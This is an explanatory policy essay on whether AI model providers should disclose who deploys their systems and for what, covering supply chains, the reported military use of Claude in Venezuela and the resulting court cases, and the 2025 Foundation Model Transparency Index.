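# Should AI model providers publish who deploys their systems and for what?

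## Who supplies an AI system, who deploys it, and what could be published

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Their customers include banks, hospitals, ministries, police forces and many software firms that build the models into their own products. The public can rarely find out which organisations use a given model or for what. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists how models are used after release among the subjects developers disclose least about.

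Whether the developers should publish this information themselves is unresolved, as the dispute over the reported use of Anthropic's model Claude in a US military operation in Venezuela showed. Outside AI, arms exporters, spyware vendors, clothing brands and cloud companies have all faced demands to name the firms they deal with. Any answer depends on who stands between the company that trains a model and the person its output affects, because those intermediaries hold most of the information that could be published.

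### A welfare agency and its suppliers

In an invented example, a regional welfare agency receives more benefit claims than its staff can read, so it buys a case-sorting tool from a software firm. The tool marks each claim as routine, urgent or suspect, and officials investigate the suspect ones before they pay. The software firm has no model of its own, so its tool sends the text of every claim to an AI company's language model. The firm rents that model through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud company offers many developers' models under one account and one bill. A woman applying for housing support waits eleven weeks for her money because the tool marked her claim as suspect.

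The AI company in this story is the provider, which develops the model and makes it available to others. The software firm is an integrator, a company that builds a provider's model into its own product and sells that product. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The claimant is an affected person, someone about whom a deployed system helps to make decisions or take action. An affected person may also use the system, but this claimant never does. The provider also has a usage policy, the contractual rules on how customers may use its model.

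Other writers use these terms differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for example, applies "deployer" to the company that integrates a model into a service. One company can also fill several roles, as OpenAI does when it develops a model and runs ChatGPT on it.

| Party in the example | Other parties it can name | What it knows about the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | The marketplace; the software firm, if the firm filled in a form | At most a few lines in the firm's own words |
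| Cloud marketplace | The provider and the software firm | The same few lines, and how heavily the firm uses the model |
| Software firm (integrator) | The provider, the marketplace and the agency | That the agency sorts benefit claims; less about what officials do with the marks |
| Welfare agency (deployer) | The software firm and the claimants; the provider only if the firm names it | Everything about its own use |
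| Claimant (affected person) | The agency | Whatever the agency chooses to tell her |

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions a real chain of this kind, in which exam-monitoring software for universities repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. The paper uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see of its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing beyond that.

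Every organisation in a supply chain can add its own standing instructions to the model, but according to *Position is Power* (2025), each can see only the instructions it wrote itself. The welfare agency knows best what the system is for, but it might not know that the software firm had told the model to treat a recent change of address as a warning sign.

### Three routes from provider to deployer

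A model can reach a deployer through a direct contract, through resale, or as a download. The provider knows most about the deployer under a direct contract and least after a download.

Under a direct contract, the deployer opens an account with the provider, and the model runs on machines the provider controls. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes such a service. Anthropic operates it, but customers sign up and pay through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. New customers state their name, type of organisation, country and intended use, and Anthropic processes the text they send. If the welfare agency had bought access this way, the provider would have the agency's name and a description of the task.

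That description would still be the agency's own, and the provider would not have to check it. Cobbe and colleagues observed in 2023 that sellers of AI services typically made few checks, if any, on who their customers were or what they intended to do. They suggested know-your-customer checks, which banks already make and which require the seller to establish who a customer is and sometimes what the purchase is for.

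Resale puts another company between the two. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS marketplace for AI models, lets customers use most providers' models without describing their plans, with Anthropic as the exception. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, first-time users of Anthropic's models must enter their company name, website, industry, intended uses, and whether their users will be inside or outside the company. AWS grants access immediately after submission, which leaves little time to check the answers first. One form from an organisation's main account covers all its other accounts, and customers who connect through one particular technical entry point don't have to fill it in. In the example, the account belongs to the software firm, which could truthfully write "document tools for public bodies" without naming the agency.

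The provider cannot fill the gap by reading the traffic. Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run its models on Bedrock, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. Anthropic does require customers using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and its successors, to accept possible human review of their inputs and outputs. But AWS employees carry out that review, and under the rules in AWS's *Data retention*, current in November 2026, AWS passes none of the content to Anthropic.

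The companies chose this arrangement, and they have chosen differently before. In June 2026, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they let Anthropic receive their prompts and the model's outputs and keep them for 30 days, as InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). So a provider that says it does not know what marketplace customers do may be telling the truth, but its own contracts created that situation. It may also be able to ask those customers. An older set of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock required customers to answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and use. AWS can also question a customer when its automated checks point to a violation, and can suspend one that does not reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

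An integrator adds another step to the resale route. The software firm has the agency's name on an invoice, but whether the marketplace or the provider learns that name depends on what the contracts require.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. The agency's technicians could download such a model from a public website and install it on the agency's own computers, without signing a contract with the provider or sending it any text. Providers of open-weight models therefore have no customer list, even a secret one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that after release the developer has no central point from which to observe use.

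The provider of an open-weight model can see only a download count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from the hosting site Hugging Face when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) appeared. That figure doesn't show how many organisations deploy the model, because one organisation's automated scripts may fetch the files hundreds of times while another copies them once from a partner. Developers can embed watermarks in a model's output or fingerprints in its files, but these help to identify a model that an investigator has already found and do not reveal where else it is running. The provider also can't easily use the licence to make deployers report, because many open-weight models carry permissive open-source licences, which, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*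 (2026) points out, leave little legal room to restrict what users do.

Open-weight models hosted by cloud companies are a partial exception. AWS, for example, offers gpt-oss-120b on Bedrock, so it has a list of the accounts that use the model there, though OpenAI may not.

### Four forms of disclosure

"Publishing who uses the model" can mean several things, and the differences matter a good deal to the claimant.

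Aggregate disclosure means publishing totals without names. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, suggests breakdowns by sector, country and use. The agency would appear only as part of a figure such as "public administration: 4 per cent of usage".

Named disclosure identifies individual deployers or customers. The entry would be the agency's name and nothing more.

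Named disclosure with purpose also includes what each deployer uses the system for, such as "regional welfare agency, to select benefit claims for investigation". A complete list of this kind is a deployer register.

A confidential register can hold the same entries, but only a regulator, legislature or auditor can read them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "pragmatically confidential" government register, but it would list models and their developers, not the organisations that deploy them. One precedent the paper cites, the US Federal Select Agent Program, is closer to the welfare case because it keeps a database of the organisations that handle certain regulated substances, recording which substances each one handles and who has access to them.

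| Form | Affected person | Journalist | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregate | Do public bodies in my country use this model at all? | In which sectors is use growing? | Which sectors should we inspect first? |
| Named | Is my welfare agency a customer? | Which agencies should I ask for records? | Whom must we warn about a faulty model? |
| Named with purpose | Does the agency use it on claims like mine? | Does this use break the provider's usage policy? | Does this deployment need an assessment or a permit? |
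| Confidential register | Has the regulator looked at my agency's system? | How many deployments has the regulator examined? | Who uses the model for what, including uses too sensitive to publish? |

Even the fullest public entry would not show the claimant whether the tool caused her own delay, but she would learn from it that she has reason to ask, and whom to ask. She could not learn this much from aggregate figures. The same difference arises in European data protection law. People have a right to learn who receives their personal data, but an organisation that does not know the recipients' identities may give categories of recipient instead. Cobbe and colleagues regard the categories as significantly less useful.

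A provider acting alone could not fill in every row. If the company in the example published its complete customer list, the list would show the software firm at best, and readers could not use it to identify the agency. To include the agency, either integrators must report their customers up the supply chain or deployers must register themselves. Pratt and Tanjaya lean towards having the organisations that run applications collect the information and providers combine and publish it. They also found that, without agreed duties, the parties engage in "finger-pointing" over who is responsible for disclosure.

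### The argument for publication

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

1. People can contest a system only if they know that an organisation uses it on them.
2. Outsiders can check whether a provider enforces its usage policy only if they know what customers use the model for.
3. Investigators can trace a fault in a model to the people it harmed only if they know where organisations have deployed it.
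4. Contesting, checking and tracing are worth having, and they will not happen reliably unless providers publish what they know or can find out.
5. Therefore providers should publish who deploys their models and for what.

The first premise is nearly self-evident, and the ignorance it describes is widespread. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that people may use an application without knowing that a model powers it. The claimant is further removed, because the claimant does not use the application at all. A provider's usage policy may forbid customers to let the model refuse benefits without human review, but readers of the policy cannot tell whether any customer breaks that rule, because the provider and the cloud company check compliance in private.

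Tracing the supply chain matters because faults spread along it. Cobbe and colleagues explain that if a model is biased against a group of people, every application built on it inherits the bias, and the firms downstream may not notice until something odd happens. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes this problem in hiring software, where each company can claim that its own part complies with the rules while the assembled system discriminates.

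Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A letter from the agency would help the claimant more than an entry in a provider's list, and a confidential register might be enough for tracing faults. Publication is hardest to replace when outsiders want to check whether a provider enforces its usage policy, because otherwise the provider both writes the rules and judges its own enforcement.

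Outsiders can try to assemble the information themselves. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and mapped a network of about 9,700 organisations and other actors. Their data include two-step chains, such as the Chinese company ByteDance reaching OpenAI's models through a Microsoft cloud licence. But they worked largely from news articles, press releases and company blogs, and they acknowledge that private deals are missing. Their method would probably miss a small software firm's sale to a regional welfare agency, for example.

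Opponents of publication raise three objections, which experience with factory lists and company ownership registers can help to test. The first is that customers expect a supplier to keep their business confidential, and contracts often require it to. The second is that competitors can exploit a customer list, since a provider's rivals can see whom to approach and a deployer's rivals can learn about its plans. The third is that publication creates a security risk, because attackers can identify targets from an entry linking a named organisation to a model and a task, and an entry for a police force or an army may expose its operations.

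## A military operation in Venezuela: provider, integrator and deployer each decline to answer

The security objection is strongest when the deployer is a military. US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Six weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation. Anthropic would neither confirm nor deny this, and the US Department of Defense declined to comment. Palantir Technologies, the data company whose software had given the military access to Claude, did not immediately reply.

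### How Claude reached the military

Anthropic was the provider, Palantir the integrator, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, the deployer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* (Lin, 2026), a federal judge's order in a lawsuit that grew out of the affair. In March 2025 the department also began to use Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic designed for national security work. Anthropic trained them to work with classified documents, which commercial versions of Claude may refuse to handle. Claude Gov also ran on partners' platforms. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions two routes into classified work, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform and Amazon's Top Secret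 Cloud.

Anthropic also had a direct contract, a two-year agreement of July 2025 worth up to $200 million, but Claude reached military operations through a partner's platform. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), once Claude supports operations on such a platform, the company has no continuing access to it, cannot operate the monitoring tools, lacks "direct visibility into how the model is being used", and can influence the model only before deployment. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, described the same arrangement to Mathews (2026) in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense' AI products*: "It's our stack that runs the LLMs", meaning that large language models such as Claude run inside Palantir's software.

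Outsiders also had trouble working out which rules applied. Anthropic's public usage policy forbids customers to use Claude to facilitate violence, but the military worked under an addendum that removed some of the public restrictions, so the policy alone doesn't show whether an armed raid broke the rules. According to Anthropic's brief, the military's rules still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance, "among other things". *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) reported a further ban on "lethal" and "kinetic" uses, and argued that any direct part in the gunfire would probably have violated it. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied. Readers would need to know the exact rules and what Claude did in Caracas to judge whether it had.

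### What the reports rest on

The Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) also carried, cites "people familiar with the matter" who said the military had used Claude through the partnership with Palantir. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two unnamed sources who said the military used Claude during the active operation, not only to prepare for it. Neither outlet could establish what Claude did. The military had earlier used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

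Albergotti wrote that Claude appeared on the screens of officials who were monitoring the seizure, but he concluded that it "played no meaningful role". People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of one of its customised applications. Saying that the military used Claude in the raid could therefore mean anything from identifying a target to summarising messages. Cuba and Venezuela each reported that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel had died. The difference matters a great deal to their families, but a register entry that named only the department and the model would not tell them what Claude was used for.

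On a podcast on 6 March, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, came close to officially confirming Claude's use. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes his fear that the software might fail or refuse in "the next fight like this one". That wording implies that the military had relied on Claude in Caracas, but his quoted remarks don't describe what it did there. A month later a federal appeals court wrote that the department had used Claude since 2024 "in connection with various military operations", without specifying which ones (order reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

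### The question to Palantir

By most accounts, someone at Anthropic raised the raid with someone at Palantir afterwards. According to the Journal, as summarised in SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had deployed the model. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude, "in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", because there had been shooting. Albergotti reports that the conversation took place during a regular check-in between the two companies, and that the Palantir executive gathered from it that Anthropic disapproved.

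The Palantir executive then told the Pentagon about the exchange. An unnamed department official said in Fox News' *Maduro raid questions trigger Pentagon review* that the question had alarmed the executive. Michael later gave the outline of this account under his own name, but the department had learned of the exchange from Palantir. Officials' descriptions of Anthropic's tone therefore rest on one executive's impression of a conversation.

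Anthropic called Albergotti's account "false". Its spokesman said that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, nor with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception means an employee could still have mentioned the raid in a technical meeting, and Ma reports that Anthropic has described the inquiry as routine. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the company had never raised objections to particular military operations, and its head of policy, Sarah Heck, repeated this under oath, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, a commentary on the court case. The two sides may therefore disagree more about what the question meant than about what someone asked.

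The department treated it as a warning about supply. On 17 February its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, confirmed that it was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic, and said that the country needed partners willing to "help our warfighters win in any fight". But the talks had been going badly before the raid. Since September 2025 the department had been asking Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, and on 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. The question to Palantir was probably one of several causes of the break, though it is central in Michael's account.

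Even so, the government's lawyer argued in Lin's court that Anthropic's "questioning" of how the military used its technology was a sign that the company might turn subversive. Lin rejected the argument. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) had already warned that threatening Anthropic would teach the industry that "responsibility is a liability". The risk of asking matters for any duty to publish, because a provider that cannot see how a deployer uses its model has to ask someone who can.

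### From the review to the courts

Anthropic offered to lift all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for hostile actors who might sabotage government systems. He used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March, and a further ruling for Anthropic followed in late August. The government was expected to appeal that ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found that Hegseth had stayed within his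 powers, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote that the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

Much of the public record comes from the lawsuits, although they were about the label rather than disclosure. The dates of deployment, the government's addendum and Anthropic's lack of access to its own deployed model appear in court papers.

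### The contracts of July 2025

The Intercept, a US news site, filed a separate lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act with help from a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the agreements that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments.

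The department had already published the names and sums when it announced all four awards. Defense Daily's *DoD AI Office Awards Frontier AI Contracts For Workflow Needs* reported that the awards would help the department use AI for "workflows" in different mission areas. Google promised in its announcement to "address defense challenges" and spread AI agents "across enterprise systems". A deployer register based on these statements would have included the right names but almost nothing useful about purpose.

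The contracts are more specific, committing the companies to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications that include warfighting, intelligence and logistics. According to Biddle, the department now runs tools based on those prototypes on its classified networks. All four agreements also provide for the company and the department to exchange information, so the companies were doing more than selling software. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and warfare at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first time the extent of the collaboration had been made explicit.

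The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of coming AI models for the department, in what the contracts call "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". In an extract in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, objected that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the dangers of its own products. Her objection applies equally when only the provider checks whether customers follow its usage policy. Outsiders could not have raised her objection in 2025, because neither the department's announcement nor Google's gave enough detail.

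Redactions limit what readers can learn from the documents. Only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, covers a deployment on a classified network, and The Intercept is still waiting for the equivalents from the other companies. Because contracts describe planned work, even a complete, unredacted set would not show whether soldiers used Claude in Caracas.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the department asked for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates" in an amended contract labelled P00003. Providers train models to refuse some requests as a safeguard. The phrase led to a dispute about whether the released papers were the final contracts. A separate page, which both parties signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003.

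OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the document seemed to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked about the document, a government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said that the department needed more time to look into it. A department official suggested "stray voltage or wires crossing" as an explanation.

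The signed page doesn't settle the matter, because if the draft and the final text both carried the label P00003, OpenAI could have signed a version without the clause, as it says. The lawyer's first answer counts against that explanation, but its quick retraction makes it hard to rely on. The department or OpenAI could resolve this by releasing the relevant page of the signed contract.

### How the parties pass responsibility along

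Each party had a reason to let someone else answer questions about the raid. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy and its partners. Its spokesman said in February that any use of Claude must comply with the policy, and added, "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance." Two months later the company told the appeals court that it had no ability to enforce the policy in the department's operational deployments. Both statements can be true if compliance depends on what the partners report back. But the first was meant to reassure the public that Anthropic was watching its customers, and the second to rebut the charge that it could sabotage them.

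The department pointed to its legal authority and said during the negotiations that it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". That answers who decides but not whether the public may learn what the department decided, since a lawful use can be public or secret.

Palantir said the least. Albergotti writes that the company, as a matter of principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. Karp told Mathews that he did not want to "out conversations", though he did say that the department was not using AI for domestic mass surveillance. Officials were also selective about what they disclosed. The department declined to comment to the Journal, but unnamed officials soon described Anthropic's private exchange with Palantir to several news outlets.

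| Party | Its answer about the raid | What it could know | What it controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (provider) | Could not comment on any specific operation | Little after deployment, unless a partner told it | The model's training and the terms of supply |
| Palantir (integrator) | No immediate reply; its chief executive later declined to describe the discussions | That its software ran Claude, and probably which military users had access | Where its software used a language model, and for what |
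| Department of Defense (deployer) | No comment | Everything about its own use | The operation, and what to keep secret |

Researchers had described the pattern before this case. Cobbe and colleagues' "accountability horizon" fits Anthropic's position, since Anthropic's view of the chain ended roughly where Palantir's software began. Widder and Nafus (2023) found a matching attitude among the 27 AI engineers they interviewed for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. The engineers often regarded the questions in ethics guidelines as outside their power or their job, and many thought such questions belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. Widder and Nafus connect this with modular construction, in which engineers assemble a system from parts made by others. In the Venezuelan case, if the reports are right, somebody at Anthropic did look beyond the company's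 part, and the department held it against the company.

### Who should owe the disclosure?

One possible rule is that whoever has the information must disclose it. The rule works well in the hypothetical welfare case, because the agency knows what its sorting tool does and can easily say so. Nobody has to investigate a customer, and an integrator such as Palantir cannot avoid disclosure by saying that it neither trained the model nor gave the orders.

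The information rule also gives providers a reason to avoid learning how their systems are used. A provider could escape the duty by writing contracts that keep this information from it. Under the rule, Anthropic would have shed part of its duty to report on Bedrock customers when it gave up receiving their prompts in 2026. The rule would also discourage questions. Anthropic would have had to publish whatever Palantir told it about what Claude did in Caracas, so Palantir would have had good reason not to answer. Secrecy law also usually forbids the people who know most about a military raid from speaking about it.

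The alternative is to make whoever controls the use disclose it. The parties agreed that in this case the department had control. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and Anthropic offered contract wording that disclaimed any right to "control or veto" them. Albergotti compares the provider to a fighter jet maker, which tells the air force at what G-force the plane becomes unreliable but doesn't demand a promise that no pilot will exceed it. On this view, Anthropic should publish what Claude cannot safely do, and the department should account for how it used Claude.

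The department decides both how it uses AI and how much of that use to disclose. The Intercept had to sue for redacted contracts, and public inventories of government AI commonly exempt defence. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* reports that the department deleted public records of some AI surveillance contracts. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) announces another suit, over records of how senior military officials use generative AI. Some of this secrecy protects operations, since an enemy who learns which software planned a raid may learn how to disrupt the next one. But that argument is weaker for concealing only the fact that the military used Claude, which an under secretary discussed on a podcast two months after the raid.

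Control is also divided. The department may want a model that seldom refuses, but only the provider can train one. The control rule therefore makes more sense applied to each decision than used to pick one party for the whole chain. The provider would disclose which models it supplies to which direct customers, under what terms, and with what exceptions to its usage policy. The integrator would disclose which of its products contain the model and which public bodies buy them, and the deployer would disclose the purpose. Any party holding relevant information would have a separate duty to pass it along the chain to the party that has to answer for it. Palantir would have to give Anthropic enough detail to check compliance with the usage policy, and neither company could treat asking about use as a hostile act.

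Dividing the duty might bring back the finger-pointing that Pratt and Tanjaya found. But if the law or the contracts assigned each item in advance, it would at least be clear who had failed to answer. The deployer's purpose would still go unpublished where the deployer may lawfully keep it secret. A confidential register could partly address this by letting members of a congressional committee read what Claude did in Caracas without revealing it to an enemy.

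Anthropic could have disclosed its part without revealing any secrets. It could have published when the department began using its models, what rules applied, and that it could not see whether the military followed them. All three facts are now in public court records, where Anthropic cited the last one to defend itself against the accusation that it might sabotage military operations.

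## What AI companies publish about their customers now

Most organisations that buy AI models are outside the military, and secrecy law seldom stops a provider from naming a bank or a welfare agency as a customer. Providers have a few legal duties to disclose information, but otherwise they decide for themselves what to publish. In the most detailed survey of their choices, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. Providers publish their rules and sometimes totals, but the clearest examples of named deployers come from their marketing.

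### How the index works

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model. Wan and colleagues measured transparency with 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a company one point for each piece of information it discloses, such as the energy it used to train its model. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover what happens after release. Two team members independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 cases and settled the other 138 by discussion.

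The Stanford research centre that runs the index counted only what companies themselves disclose, not what journalists or customers reveal. Seven companies wrote their own reports: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The centre's team compiled the reports on Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct or add to the record, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

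Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a final average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The score fell partly because the tests were harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. Companies also became less willing to take part. Only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, was among those that declined.

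The December 2025 edition is still the latest that Stanford lists, although a journal published the paper in 2026. That edition covers each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since replaced both, and the companies may disclose more or less about those.

### Who are the five biggest customers?

Three of the indicators directly concern who deploys a model. Wan and colleagues asked each company to name the five enterprises that use its model most, its five largest government contracts, and the five leading products that outside firms have built on the model. They chose to ask for a top five on several subjects because companies had disclosed nothing about those subjects in earlier editions.

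The team also supplied sample answers, which show that it wanted providers to name their customers and, for governments, to state the purpose too. The enterprise sample lists five names. The government sample includes a country that uses the product to summarise legal documents in its lower courts. Even a provider that answered perfectly would disclose at most 15 names. Those names would almost certainly not include the regional welfare agency, though they might include the software firm's claim-sorting tool if it sold very well.

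IBM, the highest scorer, named no customer under any of the three indicators. When asked for its top enterprise users, IBM said it had no outside usage data for its Granite models. The scorers refused the point because IBM could have ranked customers by revenue instead. They accepted much the same answer on external products, even though IBM added, "We know who our clients are". They also gave IBM the point for government contracts because, although it listed none, it explained that it could not share such details without the customer's consent.

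Writer, a US company that sells AI mainly to businesses, came second overall. It described its top five enterprise users as a beauty brand, two financial services companies, a consulting company and an insurance company, all "global", and the scorers accepted these descriptions in place of names. Writer also earned the point for external products by explaining that customers build them through Amazon Bedrock and that it sees little of what they do there. It did not earn the point for government contracts. It said only that it had an "immaterial number" of government users, including US state governments, and the scorers noted that it neither listed contracts nor gave a reason for leaving them out, such as a non-disclosure agreement. Writer still disclosed slightly more about its government customers than IBM did.

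The other companies' scores partly reveal what they disclosed about their customers. The three customer indicators belong to a group of seven that Wan and colleagues call "impact". The other four cover the company's own products, the number of people who use them, the split between consumers and enterprises, and the model's benefits. AI21 Labs earned five of the seven points, so it must have satisfied at least one customer indicator, either by giving names or by giving an accepted reason for omitting them. Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI earned no impact points, so they satisfied none. The table converts the published percentages into points. "Usage data" is a separate group of five indicators about how much customers use the model, for what and where.

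| Company | Total (of 100) | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Customer indicators satisfied (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | 4 | 6 | External products and government contracts, with no customer named |
| Writer | 72 | 5 | 6 | External products and enterprise users, with no customer named |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 1 | 5 | At least one |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 2 | At most two |
| Google | 41 | 0 | 2 | At most two |
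| Amazon | 39 | 1 | 0 | None |
| OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 1 | At most one |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Meta | 31 | 0 | 1 | At most one |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Mistral | 18 | 0 | 1 | At most one |
| Midjourney | 14 | 1 | 2 | At most two |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0 | None |

The index sometimes understates what the public can find out. Under the team's rules, the Pentagon's announcement of its xAI contract could not improve xAI's score, but a journalist can still use the announcement to learn who deploys xAI's models.

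Companies more readily name the businesses they sell through than their customers. Nine of the 13 disclosed their main distribution channels. IBM listed its own platform, watsonx.ai, and four outside services that host Granite or offer it for download. Readers can use such a list to see which companies to ask about customers, though those companies may be no more willing than the model provider to name them.

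### Points for not knowing

On average, companies earned 25 per cent of the points for usage data and 29 per cent for impact. They disclose even less than these low scores suggest, because a company can earn a point without supplying the information. Under a rule introduced in 2025, Wan and colleagues award the point if a company states that it lacks the information and names whoever holds it. They generally also award it if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so clearly.

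There is a good case for this rule. A developer that trains its model on a rented cloud may not know how much energy the machines used, and it seems unfair to mark the developer down for information the cloud company hasn't disclosed. Naming the holder of the information also lets outsiders know whom to ask.

The scorers were more lenient than the rule. IBM earned three of its four usage-data points with the same reply, that its terms deny it access to outside usage data from watsonx.ai, "even though watsonx.ai is owned and operated by IBM". It could not name another company that held the data, because it runs the platform itself. Customers may well value those terms, since businesses often do not want a supplier to study their traffic. But IBM chose those terms, as Anthropic chose its arrangement with Amazon.

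The scorers were more generous still to Writer, which earned four of its five usage-data points by answering "Not disclosed" or "No disclosure to company", without saying who held the information. Writer held at least some of it, since elsewhere in its report it put its platform's monthly active users at about 40,000 and the enterprise share of usage at about 75 per cent, and mentioned that it had "broad use case data and usage analytics".

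These answers account for seven of the 16 points that the 13 companies earned in total for usage data. Without them, the average score would fall from 25 per cent to 14 per cent.

A company can therefore earn a high total even if some of its answers to the team's questions contain no information about customers. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* correctly presents the score of 95 as the highest in the index's history. IBM earned it largely on subjects other than customers. For example, it gained every point for what went into its model, and it disclosed a cost of about $10 million for one version. A reader who took 95 to mean that IBM publishes nearly everything about who uses Granite would be badly misled. The team could fix this by scoring disclosed information and explained gaps separately, which would still reward a company for admitting what it does not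 know.

### Reasons for silence

Anthropic left 27 of the 100 indicators unanswered, each time because the information was "proprietary and not disclosed publicly to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This general objection about competition may be sound for a training method that a rival could copy, but because the wording is identical for all 27 items, readers can't tell which of them would help a rival. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 indicators.

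Google did so on 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them. It said that details of training data could help attackers poison the data by planting harmful material in sources they know the company uses. Figures on computing power, it said, could expose trade secrets and make the model easier to reverse-engineer. It also said that the total cost of development was confidential business information and that the industry had no standard method for reporting environmental effects.

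Only one of Google's reasons concerns deployers. Google said that some aspects of identifying its most important distribution channels and downstream effects were too complex to measure. That could explain why Google has no exact ranking of its customers, but it is no reason to withhold the names of customers it already knows, since Google didn't need a ranking to announce its Pentagon contract in July 2025.

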